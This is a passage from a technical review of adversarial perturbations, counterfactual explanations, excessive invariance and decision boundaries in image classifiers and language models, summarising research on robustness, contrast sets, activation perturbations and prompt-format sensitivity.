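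If people give the altered image a new label, the perturbation is no longer adversarial in the usual sense. The experiment shows that robust models and people respond to many of the same patterns, not that people share the standard network's weakness. The match is incomplete, as people needed perturbations about twice as long as a second robust network did for the same amount of disruption. Perturbations made using a less robust model, trained against perturbations of length 1, also affected people much less than those made using models trained against lengths of 3 or 10.

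### When the original label no longer fits

Attacks on robust networks can change what people see even at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong.

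The raters judged 727 of these images invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network. Some showed a clear picture of the wrong class, and others no longer showed any clear object.

Robust accuracy counts every invalid image as a failure of the network. Excluding these images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The team estimates that people would score 90.46% on all the attacked images and 96.46% on the valid ones.

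The same study asked how far larger networks and more data could raise robustness. The researchers trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the loss under attack, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are fitted constants, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. With perfectly realistic artificial images, the fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching the estimated human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

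The agreement between the predicted ceiling and the human estimate could be a coincidence, although Bartoldson and colleagues treat it as support for both. The ceiling is a long extrapolation from one family of networks. The human estimate comes from three researchers and assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images on which the network succeeded. The raters also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images, so the attack did not cause all their errors. The attack targeted a network, so the estimate does not show how people would fare against perturbations designed to fool people.

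The invalid images are stronger evidence than the matching numbers. They show that a perturbation within a budget of 8/255 can change the label a person would give, at least for small images and very robust networks.

### Robust networks still accept noise

A network with high robust accuracy can still confidently assign a class to images that people can't recognise. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, including one from Bartoldson and colleagues' study. They started from random noise and followed each network's gradient until the network was at least 90% confident in a chosen class. The resulting images still looked like noise for standard networks and for a network with 43% robust accuracy. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, but its images for most other classes were unrecognisable.

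The researchers also estimated how many dimensions these images vary along. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the images' main directions, their estimate is

(Σλ)² / Σλ².

This measure equals the number of directions if they all have the same variance, and is close to 1 if a single direction dominates. For real photographs of one class, it was about 10. For images that a standard network confidently assigned to one class, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. The most robust networks averaged about 250, and the recognisable horse, dog and deer came from classes with values between 80 and 140.

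Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks will not become fully robust until these numbers approach those of real photographs. But their estimate partly measures robustness itself. The images start as random noise, which varies in every direction. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change, so its images are still almost entirely noise and score close to the maximum. A robust network requires a larger change, which leaves less of the noise.

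The same problem affects their results for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Images that CLIP matched strongly with "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise and varied along more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. Using a string of random letters as the text gave much the same result. The pictures are more direct evidence that these models respond strongly to images in which people see nothing, though the team judged them by eye without testing them on a panel of observers.

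## Does a flipping perturbation explain a decision?

Suppose a bank rejects a loan application and tells the applicant that it would have approved the loan if their annual income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017 giving people such explanations of automated decisions that affect them. A minimal perturbation supports a statement of the same form, such as "if these pixels had been slightly different, the network would have classified the image as a cat". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that this is puzzling, because the same calculation seems to explain the bank's decision but to expose a baffling weakness in the image classifier.

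### Almost the same optimisation problem

To find a counterfactual explanation, Wachter and colleagues' method looks for the altered input x′ that minimises

(f(x′) − s)² + λ d(x, x′),

where x is the original input, f the model's score, s the desired score and d a distance. The weight λ sets how much the distance counts. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises a weighted sum of the same kind.

In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compared the counterfactual method with DeepFool for a linear score with weights w. If d is the squared ℓ2 distance and the input's score is m below the target, the counterfactual method changes the input by m w / (λ + ‖w‖²), and DeepFool changes it by m w / ‖w‖². Both changes point in the same direction, and their lengths become equal as λ shrinks to zero. Pawelczyk and colleagues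 also give a non-zero λ at which the two should match exactly, but that value doesn't satisfy their formula. With weights of 3 and 4 and a shortfall of 5, that λ raises the score by only 4.8. The error doesn't affect the main point, because λ can be made arbitrarily small.

They also compared the methods on two neural networks, each trained on a dataset about people. One predicts whether a court should release a defendant on bail (COMPAS), and the other predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (Adult). Two of the methods, C-CHVAE and the "natural adversarial example" attack, search the compressed space of a generative model to keep their results realistic. The table shows how similarly each pair of methods ranked the inputs by how much to change them, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

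| Attack | COMPAS, Wachter's method | COMPAS, C-CHVAE | Adult, Wachter's method | Adult, C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Natural adversarial example | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

Whether a method used a generative model mattered more than whether its inventors called it an attack or an explanation. However, Pawelczyk and colleagues used the ℓ2 norm throughout and let the methods change every input feature, including ones a person cannot change. This made the comparison fair but removed two of the differences people usually cite between explanations and attacks. The experiment shows that the algorithms are nearly interchangeable, but not whether their results should be interpreted the same way.

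### What might separate an explanation from an attack

Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial perturbation as a counterfactual under another name, but they saw two differences. Attacks usually make small changes to many input variables, while a useful explanation changes only a few. Perturbed images also seem to lie outside the range of images that could really occur.

Browne and Swift reject both distinctions. Other researchers have fooled networks by changing a single pixel, which is the sparsest possible change but explains nothing to a person. Perturbed images can also fool classifiers after being printed and photographed, so they can occur in the real world. Browne and Swift argue that the difference lies in what the inputs mean. People understand "income", but the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself. On this view, a flip cannot explain an image classifier's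 decision until researchers can describe it in terms of what the network's hidden layers represent.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that attackers can use meaningful inputs too. For example, an applicant might get a loan by claiming to own two more pets than they do, which the bank is unlikely to check. Freiesleben proposes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual need not be. A digit classifier that always gives the right label would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, because the image nearest to a particular "3" that it labels "9" would really be a 9.

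Freiesleben also notes a smaller difference, that closeness to the original input matters more for a counterfactual than for an attack. An attack still succeeds if a smaller change would have worked too, but a counterfactual that isn't the closest may include changes that have no effect on the decision. If a bank shows a rejected woman the profile of an approved man with a higher income, she may conclude that her gender counted against her, even if the higher income alone would have been enough for approval.

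Misclassification is a clear criterion when an input has an independent right answer, as a photograph of a dog does. It is harder to apply to loans because, as Browne and Swift note, a model that decides who gets a loan helps to create the outcome instead of predicting it, so there may be no separate fact for it to get wrong. The criterion also doesn't settle whether a flip explains anything, because by Freiesleben's definitions the shortest perturbation of a photograph is usually both a counterfactual and an adversarial example.

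Another proposed difference is actionability, which means that the person affected could make the change. For example, someone can save more money but can't become younger. Actionability matters when advising an applicant, but much less when trying to understand the model. If changing an applicant's race flips a hiring decision, the applicant can't act on that, but it still shows something important about the model, which is that its decision depends on race.

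Researchers still distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations in different ways. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) explicitly departs from Freiesleben and distinguishes adversarial examples by how hard they are to notice. Its method searches for a counterfactual explanation and, during the same search, saves an intermediate result whose change is still small enough to count as adversarial. It then trains the model on both.

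### Flip points and artefacts

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary argue for explaining a decision by the closest "flip point", the nearest point on the decision boundary, where two classes tie. They use this point instead of the nearest counterfactual, meaning the nearest input with a different answer, because for any input just across the boundary, another lies slightly closer to the original, so none is the nearest. In their view, the direction from an input to its closest flip point shows which features influence the decision most.

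For their network that distinguishes ships from planes, three optimisation packages and an algorithm of their own almost always found the same flip point. For fewer than 5% of images, some of the algorithms found a closer one. They also suggest adding flip points to the training data to move badly placed boundaries, and report that this can raise test accuracy from 84% to nearly 95%. But their network had only two classes and received only 200 numbers per image, which makes the search much easier than it is for ordinary image classifiers.

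A flip point is a fact about the network even if no one can interpret its direction. The direction might be a real pattern in the photographs, meaningless noise, or what philosophers of science call an artefact. An artefact is a systematic, repeatable pattern created by the interaction between an instrument and the thing it measures. For example, a sum of smooth waves that approximates a signal with a sudden jump will overshoot near the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal there, so it could help a doctor time a heartbeat but could mislead a doctor who needs the heart's voltage.

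Some perturbations may exist only because of how the network processes images, even if their patterns help to predict the labels of new photographs, as the third view holds. Early image generators, for example, left faint checkerboards in their pictures until researchers traced these to one operation in the network and corrected it. It would be a mistake to discard perturbations because they contain artefacts, or to treat them as explanations before anyone knows where the artefacts come from.

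One way to check whether a pattern comes from the photographs is to look for it with very different methods. Retraining the same network from new random weights isn't enough, because an artefact of the architecture would appear in every copy. This is another reason not to assume that a perturbation reveals something about the photographs just because it transfers between such copies.

### The nearest flip depends on the units

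Suppose a lender adds up an applicant's income and savings, both in units of £10,000, with weights of 3 and 4. If an applicant is 5 points short, the nearest flip under the ℓ2 norm is

5 × (3, 4) / 25 = (0.6, 0.8),

or £6,000 more income and £8,000 more savings. Now suppose the lender records savings in units of £1,000 instead. The savings figures become ten times as large, so the lender reduces their weight from 4 to 0.4, and every applicant keeps the same score as before. The nearest flip becomes

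5 × (3, 0.4) / 9.16 = (1.64, 0.22).

In the old units this is (1.64, 0.02), or about £16,400 more income and £200 more savings. The lender's decisions are the same, but an explanation that was mostly about savings is now almost entirely about income.

A sparse explanation still depends on the choice of units. The ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute sizes of the changes, favours changing as few inputs as possible. In this example it changes only the input with the larger weight. The applicant would need £12,500 more in savings under the first set of units, but £16,700 more income under the second.

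An example from the 2017 proposal shows the same effect in a neural network. The network predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, entrance exam score and earlier grade average. One student had an exam score of 30.5, a grade average of 3.3 and a below-average prediction. With plain ℓ2 distance, the smallest change that produced an average prediction raised the grade average to 4.4 and the exam score to 31.2. When the researchers divided each input by its standard deviation before measuring distance, the grade average stayed at 3.3 and the exam score rose to 33.0.

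Dividing by the standard deviation removes the dependence on units but makes the explanation depend on the bank's other customers. If their savings varied more, the same applicant would get a different explanation from the same decision rule. The problem is less obvious with images because all pixels share a scale, but someone still has to choose a norm and decide whether a change in colour should count as much as a change in brightness. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary leave the choice of distance to people who understand the data. That is reasonable, but the "most influential features" then depend partly on that choice.

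### Many flips of similar length

Even with a fixed distance measure, other changes may flip the decision at almost the same distance as the nearest one. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has either enough income or enough savings, and an applicant is £1,000 short on income and £1,010 short on savings. The nearest flip changes only income, although extra savings would work almost as well. Photographs usually have such alternatives, as Paiton and colleagues showed with 50 perpendicular directions per image.

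Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, produce more than one counterfactual per image. If the first removes a person's bow tie, their method locks that change so that the next must change something else, such as removing the person's hat. They also prefer one clear change to the smallest possible one. When a face is on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", a clear change to the mouth is easier to understand than faint changes to unrelated pixels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also recommends a varied set of counterfactuals for each image, each ideally changing a single concept.

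Bender and colleagues generated only one or two counterfactuals per image because they could find few distinct ones. This is far fewer than 50, partly because they allowed only realistic changes, which rules out most ways to flip a standard network's decision.

### Realistic images need help from another model

Perturbations that flip a standard network's decision usually look like noise, so *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) calls robustness necessary for making counterfactual photographs directly in pixel space. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) extended the approach to any classifier by using a diffusion model to keep the images realistic.

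The added realism doesn't guarantee a meaningful change. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) tested a method of this kind on several classifiers and checked the results with separate "oracle" classifiers. Most of the images generated for the non-robust classifiers were adversarial examples that did not show the intended class. For the one robust classifier, the oracles classified about 70% of the images as the intended class.

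Bender and colleagues explain that this can happen even when the search stays among realistic images, because a classifier's score has small local irregularities there too, and a search for the shortest flip will exploit them. Their method therefore trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradients, then checks that the original classifier's answer has changed. The check confirms the flip, but the copy and the diffusion model strongly influence which flip the search finds.

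More recent methods reduce this dependence but don't remove it. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) explains non-robust classifiers without a robust helper, but still needs a diffusion model. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) criticises other methods for relying on extra encoders and generators while neglecting the classifier's own decision boundaries. Its method reflects an image's internal features across the decision boundary. Showing the result as a picture requires training another model to turn features back into images, and the picture's details depend partly on that model.

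Researchers also disagree about what makes a counterfactual image good. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) argues that it should first be faithful to the model, and should look plausible only to the extent that the model has learned what plausible data look like. Bender and colleagues similarly prefer an ugly image that exposes a flaw to a beautiful one that hides it. Yet *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), which deals with tumour scans, judges a counterfactual by its similarity to the original image. An imperceptible perturbation would score almost perfectly by that standard, although a doctor would learn nothing about tumours from it.

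In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) start with a dictionary of directions in the internal space of a pretrained image model. They change an image along one direction at a time and use a diffusion model to draw the result. They then rank the directions by how many of the resulting images flip the decision of the classifier under study.

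They tried this on a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars, using a public dictionary of 6,144 directions. The direction most active on these images stood for "trains", which doesn't help distinguish the two classes. Ranking by flips instead put the shape of the car body first, then rail tracks, then graffiti. The images also showed that the automatic label "tracks" was too broad, because the direction stood for a view down the middle of a receding track. When the team retrained the classifier to rely less on this direction, average accuracy over the combinations of car type and track view rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the errors.

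This is good evidence that the classifier responded to the track view, because the images flipped the actual classifier's answer and retraining on that basis improved it. But the method can find only changes that are in the dictionary and that the diffusion model can draw. If a standard classifier relies on a faint texture that the diffusion model leaves out, the method may miss the texture and report a visible feature that also flips the answer. Realistic counterfactuals are therefore narrower in scope than minimal perturbations, because they show only which changes visible to people would flip the answer.

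### Where the answer changes, but not how

A boundary point shows where a network's answer changes, but not how the network computes the answer. A network that adds up evidence and a table that lists the answer for every possible input could have the same boundary. The same perturbations would then flip their answers, even though they work differently.

For someone contesting a loan, this can be an advantage, because a counterfactual tells the applicant what would have changed the outcome without requiring any knowledge of the model. Even the small law-school network has 941 weights, more than any applicant would want to read. A researcher who wants to know what the network detected in a photograph needs more information than a counterfactual provides.

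A flipping perturbation doesn't even reliably identify the evidence behind the original answer. As the two-block example based on Shah and colleagues' experiment showed, a minimal perturbation can also change parts of an image that contributed nothing to that answer. To find out which parts did contribute, researchers have to intervene inside the network.

### Changes that the network ignores

A network can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same answer after an image has been altered enough to change its true class. This is called excessive invariance. No flipping perturbation can reveal it, because a search for flips discards every alteration that doesn't change the answer.

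Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* with a network that can run backwards. The network turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, from which it can rebuild the image exactly. It chooses an ImageNet class using only 1,000 of these numbers, the logits. The team combined the logits of one photograph with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it had given the first.

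The network's error rate on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18, so it wasn't an unusually poor classifier. The team also produced close matches on an ordinary ResNet-152 by gradient descent, which suggests that the reversible design was not the cause. Any classifier has to ignore some of an image, since 1,000 logits can't record every detail. Surprisingly, the ignored part contained most of what people use to recognise the object.

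Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same image can illustrate both kinds of failure. Suppose an image looks like a cat, but the network gives it the same logits as a photograph of a dog. Compared with the dog photograph, the true class has changed but the network's answer has not. Compared with a photograph of a cat, the network has changed its answer even though the image still shows a cat. A flip from the cat photograph could in principle lead to this image, but a search for the shortest flip would stop at a much closer boundary point. A search from the dog photograph would never report the image, because the network's answer is still "dog".

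### Robust networks that people disagree with

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied the problem with small changes and human judges. For each of 100 handwritten digits, an algorithm found the most similar training image of a different class, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then made the digit more like that image, within a fixed limit on the size of the change. One member of the team also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The table shows how often at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label.

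| Allowed change (pixel values run from 0 to 1) | Made by the algorithm | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to a few pixels, about 26 on average where it worked | 55% | not reported |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 88% |

The team then tested networks on the digits that people had relabelled. On digits changed by up to 0.3 per pixel, a standard network gave the new label 33% of the time, and a network trained to resist changes of that size never did. On digits with only a few pixels changed, the figures were 80% and 56%. Each group had few images, so the percentages are rough, but every robust network in the study did worse than the standard one.

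One network came with a proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, its answer was correct and would stay the same under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits that the algorithm had altered, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's answer stays the same even when the right answer changes. An ordinary robustness test also treats the original label as correct after the change, so it counts a network as right when it keeps a label that people would now reject.

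Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such networks rely on "overly robust" features. For example, an 8 in the dataset tends to have many bright pixels. Counting them helps to recognise an 8, and small changes to the image have little effect on the count, but having many bright pixels isn't what makes a digit an 8. Training with shifted and rotated digits made robust networks agree with people more often, though those trained against large changes still did worse than a standard network.

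The budgets in these tests are about ten times the usual 8/255 for colour photographs. The team chose digits because they were the only images for which anyone had trained networks to resist such large changes. But the problem also affects photographs. In one example, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length was invisible. A network that treats all changes of that length alike will either keep the goldfinch label for the pineapple or change the label in response to noise.

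Tramèr and colleagues also prove that a better distance can't easily solve this. Suppose a distance always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Giving each new image the label of its nearest labelled image would then always be correct, so finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. A distance under which the nearest flip is always a meaningful explanation is hard to find for the same reason.

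### Testing for both failures

Researchers now look for excessive invariance in several kinds of network. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches for images that differ as much as possible while leaving a chosen unit's response unchanged, and finds that robust networks differ most from people in the complex changes they ignore. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) runs a similar search on networks that process graphs (sets of points joined by links). It finds that graphs with clearly different structures can produce the same internal activations, and that some changes to the architecture and training reduce the problem.

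For graph problems, unlike photographs, an exact algorithm can calculate whether an edit changes the right answer. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) uses this to test networks trained to ignore edits that leave the answer the same. The training also made them less responsive to some edits that change the answer. Out of 1,000 such edits, between 179 and 354 changed an ordinary network's output but not the specially trained one's, depending on the architecture and training run. The reverse happened for only 6 to 16.

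The damage appeared when the researchers attached something new to a graph. If they had tested only edits inside the original graph, they would have concluded that the training improved invariance and preserved sensitivity. A robustness test with only one kind of answer-changing edit therefore can't rule out excessive invariance, because a network can respond correctly to that kind and ignore another.

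## Does the method work on language models?

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a logit to every token that could come next. It is therefore a classifier of the next token, with perhaps 50,000 classes. But text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, because every edit replaces, adds or removes at least one token. There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts. Inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace most of the words and keep the meaning. Open-ended answers also don't have a single decision boundary. With 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token replies, and many of them mean the same thing.

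The method therefore suits tasks with a short list of answers, such as classification and multiple-choice questions. Even for these tasks, researchers have had to replace the minimal perturbation with edits to the text, perturbations of the model's internal activations, or maps of the boundaries in tasks with only two numbers as input.

### Minimal edits to text

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) defines the boundary around a text as all the texts within some distance of it, together with their correct labels. This definition works for discrete inputs, but someone has to choose the distance. The team left that choice to experts, who made small edits that usually change the correct label. A contrast set is a handful of such edits to one test example.

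In one pair, an astronaut's career progressed normally "once she was picked" by NASA. The edit replaces "once" with "before", which reverses the order of events. Another task is to decide which word a phrase modifies. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last four words describe the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", the last three describe the demanding.

The table shows percentage scores on each task's own measure for models that were at or near the best of their time. The last column gives the percentage of sets in which the model got the original and every edited version right.

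| Task | Original test | Edited texts | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Order of two events | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| Reading questions with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

Team members who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on original film reviews and 93.9% on edited ones. On three other tasks their scores fell by 1 to 7 points, so the edited texts were not much harder for people.

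These failures are mostly the reverse of adversarial examples. The two reviews in a pair have opposite correct labels, so a model that gets exactly one right has given both the same label. If the original reviews in the pairs were typical of the test set, the scores imply that this happened in about 22% of pairs and that the model almost never got both wrong. Contrast sets therefore expose excessive invariance, as the relabelled digits did for image classifiers. They don't locate the model's nearest boundary point, because the experts deliberately wrote them without consulting a model. A perfect score would not prove much, since a few edits cover only a small fraction of the texts similar to the original.

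In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) search for a classifier's own decision boundary. They first train a second language model to fill gaps in a text to suit a given label. MiCE then blanks out the words with the largest gradients and has the second model fill the gaps to suit a different label. It uses binary search to adjust the share of words blanked out, looking for a small edit that flips the classifier's answer.

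MiCE flipped the answer for all 5,000 film reviews tested and for more than 90% of reading questions. The average edit changed 17% of the words in a review and 33% in a reading passage, far more than an imperceptible change. But in one glowing review, changing only the rating at the end from "7/10" to "4/10" made the classifier label it negative. A person would still call the review positive, so this is an adversarial example in the usual sense. Among 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review, Ross and colleagues found that MiCE inserted and removed ratings far more often than their frequency would predict. The classifier had apparently learned to give a rating more weight than the rest of the review.

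That useful discovery came from a pattern across many flips. A single edit is harder to interpret. On 76 reviews that people had also edited, MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people changed, so the same review can have quite different flips. MiCE also stops at the first edit that succeeds, even though part of that edit might have been enough. The helper model also influences which flip the search finds, as it does with realistic counterfactual images.

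Asking a language model to write the edit itself works poorly. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a trade-off between changing the model's answer and keeping the edit small. Without further instruction, models changed far more than necessary. Prompting them to predict their own answer to the edited text did not help significantly.

### Perturbing activations

Inside the model, distance is easy to define again, because the first layer turns each token into a vector of d numbers. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, added perturbations to these vectors and followed the gradient until the model produced an exact sequence of randomly chosen tokens. The longest sequence that succeeded in half of the attempts had a length of about

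t_max = κ f a / n.

Here a is the number of tokens whose vectors the attacker may change, f is the share of each vector's coordinates that may change, and n is the number of texts that one perturbation must steer at once, each to its own target. The constant κ depends on the model. It was about 128 for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, so changing one token's vector was enough to control about 128 tokens of output. If the attacker may change only a quarter of that vector's coordinates and must steer two texts at once, the formula gives 16 tokens.

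Fort explains this by counting dimensions: an attacker who controls many more dimensions than the output has can nearly always reach the desired output. To compare models, Fort calculated how many bits of input the attacker needs for each bit of output,

χ = d p / (κ log₂ V),

where p is the number of bits per coordinate and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For the smallest Pythia model this is 512 × 16 / (24.2 × 15.6), or about 22. The five Pythia models ranged from 15 to 25, which Fort calls remarkably constant, but another model, Phi-1, needed 49. Nor did κ always rise with d, as the theory predicts. It fell from 128 to 105 between the two largest Pythia models, although d rose from 2,048 to 2,560.

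Replacing whole tokens is a much weaker attack. On the smallest model, Fort had to replace about eight input tokens to dictate one output token. But measured in bits, the two attacks differ by a factor of only 2.6, which supports the idea that the number of dimensions matters.

These experiments measure how much a perturbation can control a model's output. Fort set no limit on the perturbation's norm and left limited perturbations to future work, so the scaling law gives no information about the distance to a decision boundary.

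Other researchers have measured how the output changes as activations move gradually. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved from one prompt's activations to another's. The output hardly changed within large regions but changed sharply at the borders between them, and the path typically crossed only one border. Models with random weights had no such regions, and the borders were sharper in larger models and after more training. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) also reports that small perturbations to activations from ordinary text have little effect. It rotates an early layer's activation vector towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measures the effect near the end of the network.

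Margins can be tiny despite this stability, because a boundary may be very close in only a few directions, and a path between two ordinary prompts is unlikely to follow one of them. Image classifiers can likewise be stable under random noise and still have tiny margins.

A change in activations that flips a model's answer also may not correspond to any text. Suppose the answer flips when the vector for "good" moves 0.3 in some direction, but the nearest other token's vector is 1.1 away in a different direction. No token has a vector at the flip point, so no user could type it. The flip shows that the later layers are sensitive in that direction, but not that any edit to the text would change the answer. To link the flip to text, researchers would have to find real texts whose activations differ along the same direction, predict which answers should change, and check. As Fort points out, this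 problem matters less for systems that feed images or retrieved documents into the model directly as vectors, because their inputs are not limited to word vectors.

### Mapping a whole boundary

When the input is only two numbers, researchers can map the decision boundary by querying a grid of points, without searching for it. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) did this in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Their prompt listed pairs of numbers labelled "Foo" or "Bar" and asked for the label of a new pair. They queried every point on a 50 by 50 grid, which took 2,500 queries per map.

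A straight line could separate the two classes, and standard classifiers produced smooth boundaries. The language models, including GPT-4o, produced ragged ones, with patches of one label inside the other's region. Image classifiers seemed to have one connected region per class, but their inputs have thousands of dimensions through which two patches can join. The input here is just two numbers, so the patches are separate, at least at the grid's resolution.

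Increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 8 to 256 improved accuracy but did not smooth the boundary. Shuffling the same 32 examples moved the boundary, as did renaming the labels. Storing one model's weights with 4 bits instead of 8 changed its answers where it had been least certain. An in-context boundary therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so a distance measured under one prompt may not hold under another.

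The transformer design does not seem to cause the rough boundaries, because small transformers that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch on artificial classification tasks had smooth ones. Training Llama-3-8B's embedding or attention layers on such tasks also smoothed its boundaries, but training only the output layer helped less. This suggests that part of the problem is how language models represent numbers, since the vectors for "49" and "50" aren't necessarily close together. Zhao and colleagues judged smoothness by eye, and newer models may have smoother boundaries.

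### Sensitivity to formatting

Formatting changes are the changes to text that people are most likely to ignore. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering style. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks and subtracted the worst accuracy from the best. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, tested with more formats, the median was 6.4 and the largest was 56. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between examples shifted accuracy by 30 points.

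Much of this apparent sensitivity may come from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 differently worded and formatted prompts. When they scored Gemma-2 on science questions by the probabilities it gave to the listed options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged Gemma-2's written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analysed 140,000 answers from four models and likewise found that differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether software could parse the answer.

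The average score can stay stable even when many individual answers change, because answers that become right cancel out answers that become wrong. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 300 questions under all 12 prompts. For 27% of the questions, at least one prompt changed whether the answer was right, and for one set of hard science questions, 48% did. The team took the high agreement as evidence of robustness. That is fair for benchmark scores, but research on decision boundaries is concerned with changes in individual answers.

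*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most harmful change of each kind.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other changes to words | Extra quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
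| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding that badly disrupted the smallest model had little effect on the two commercial models, both from 2025, but changes to words hurt their performance about as much as that of the other models. Picking the worst change of each kind exaggerates the typical effect. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2 points.

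Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation between right and wrong answers comes from the wording. A question that a model gets right in a share p of its versions contributes p(1 − p) to that amount. Wording accounted for about half of the total variation in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. A large share can come from a small fraction of the questions. If a model always gets 80% of the questions right and gets the rest right half the time, wording accounts for 56% of the variation but affects only a fifth of the questions. The team also ran each prompt only once, so some of the variation may be random.

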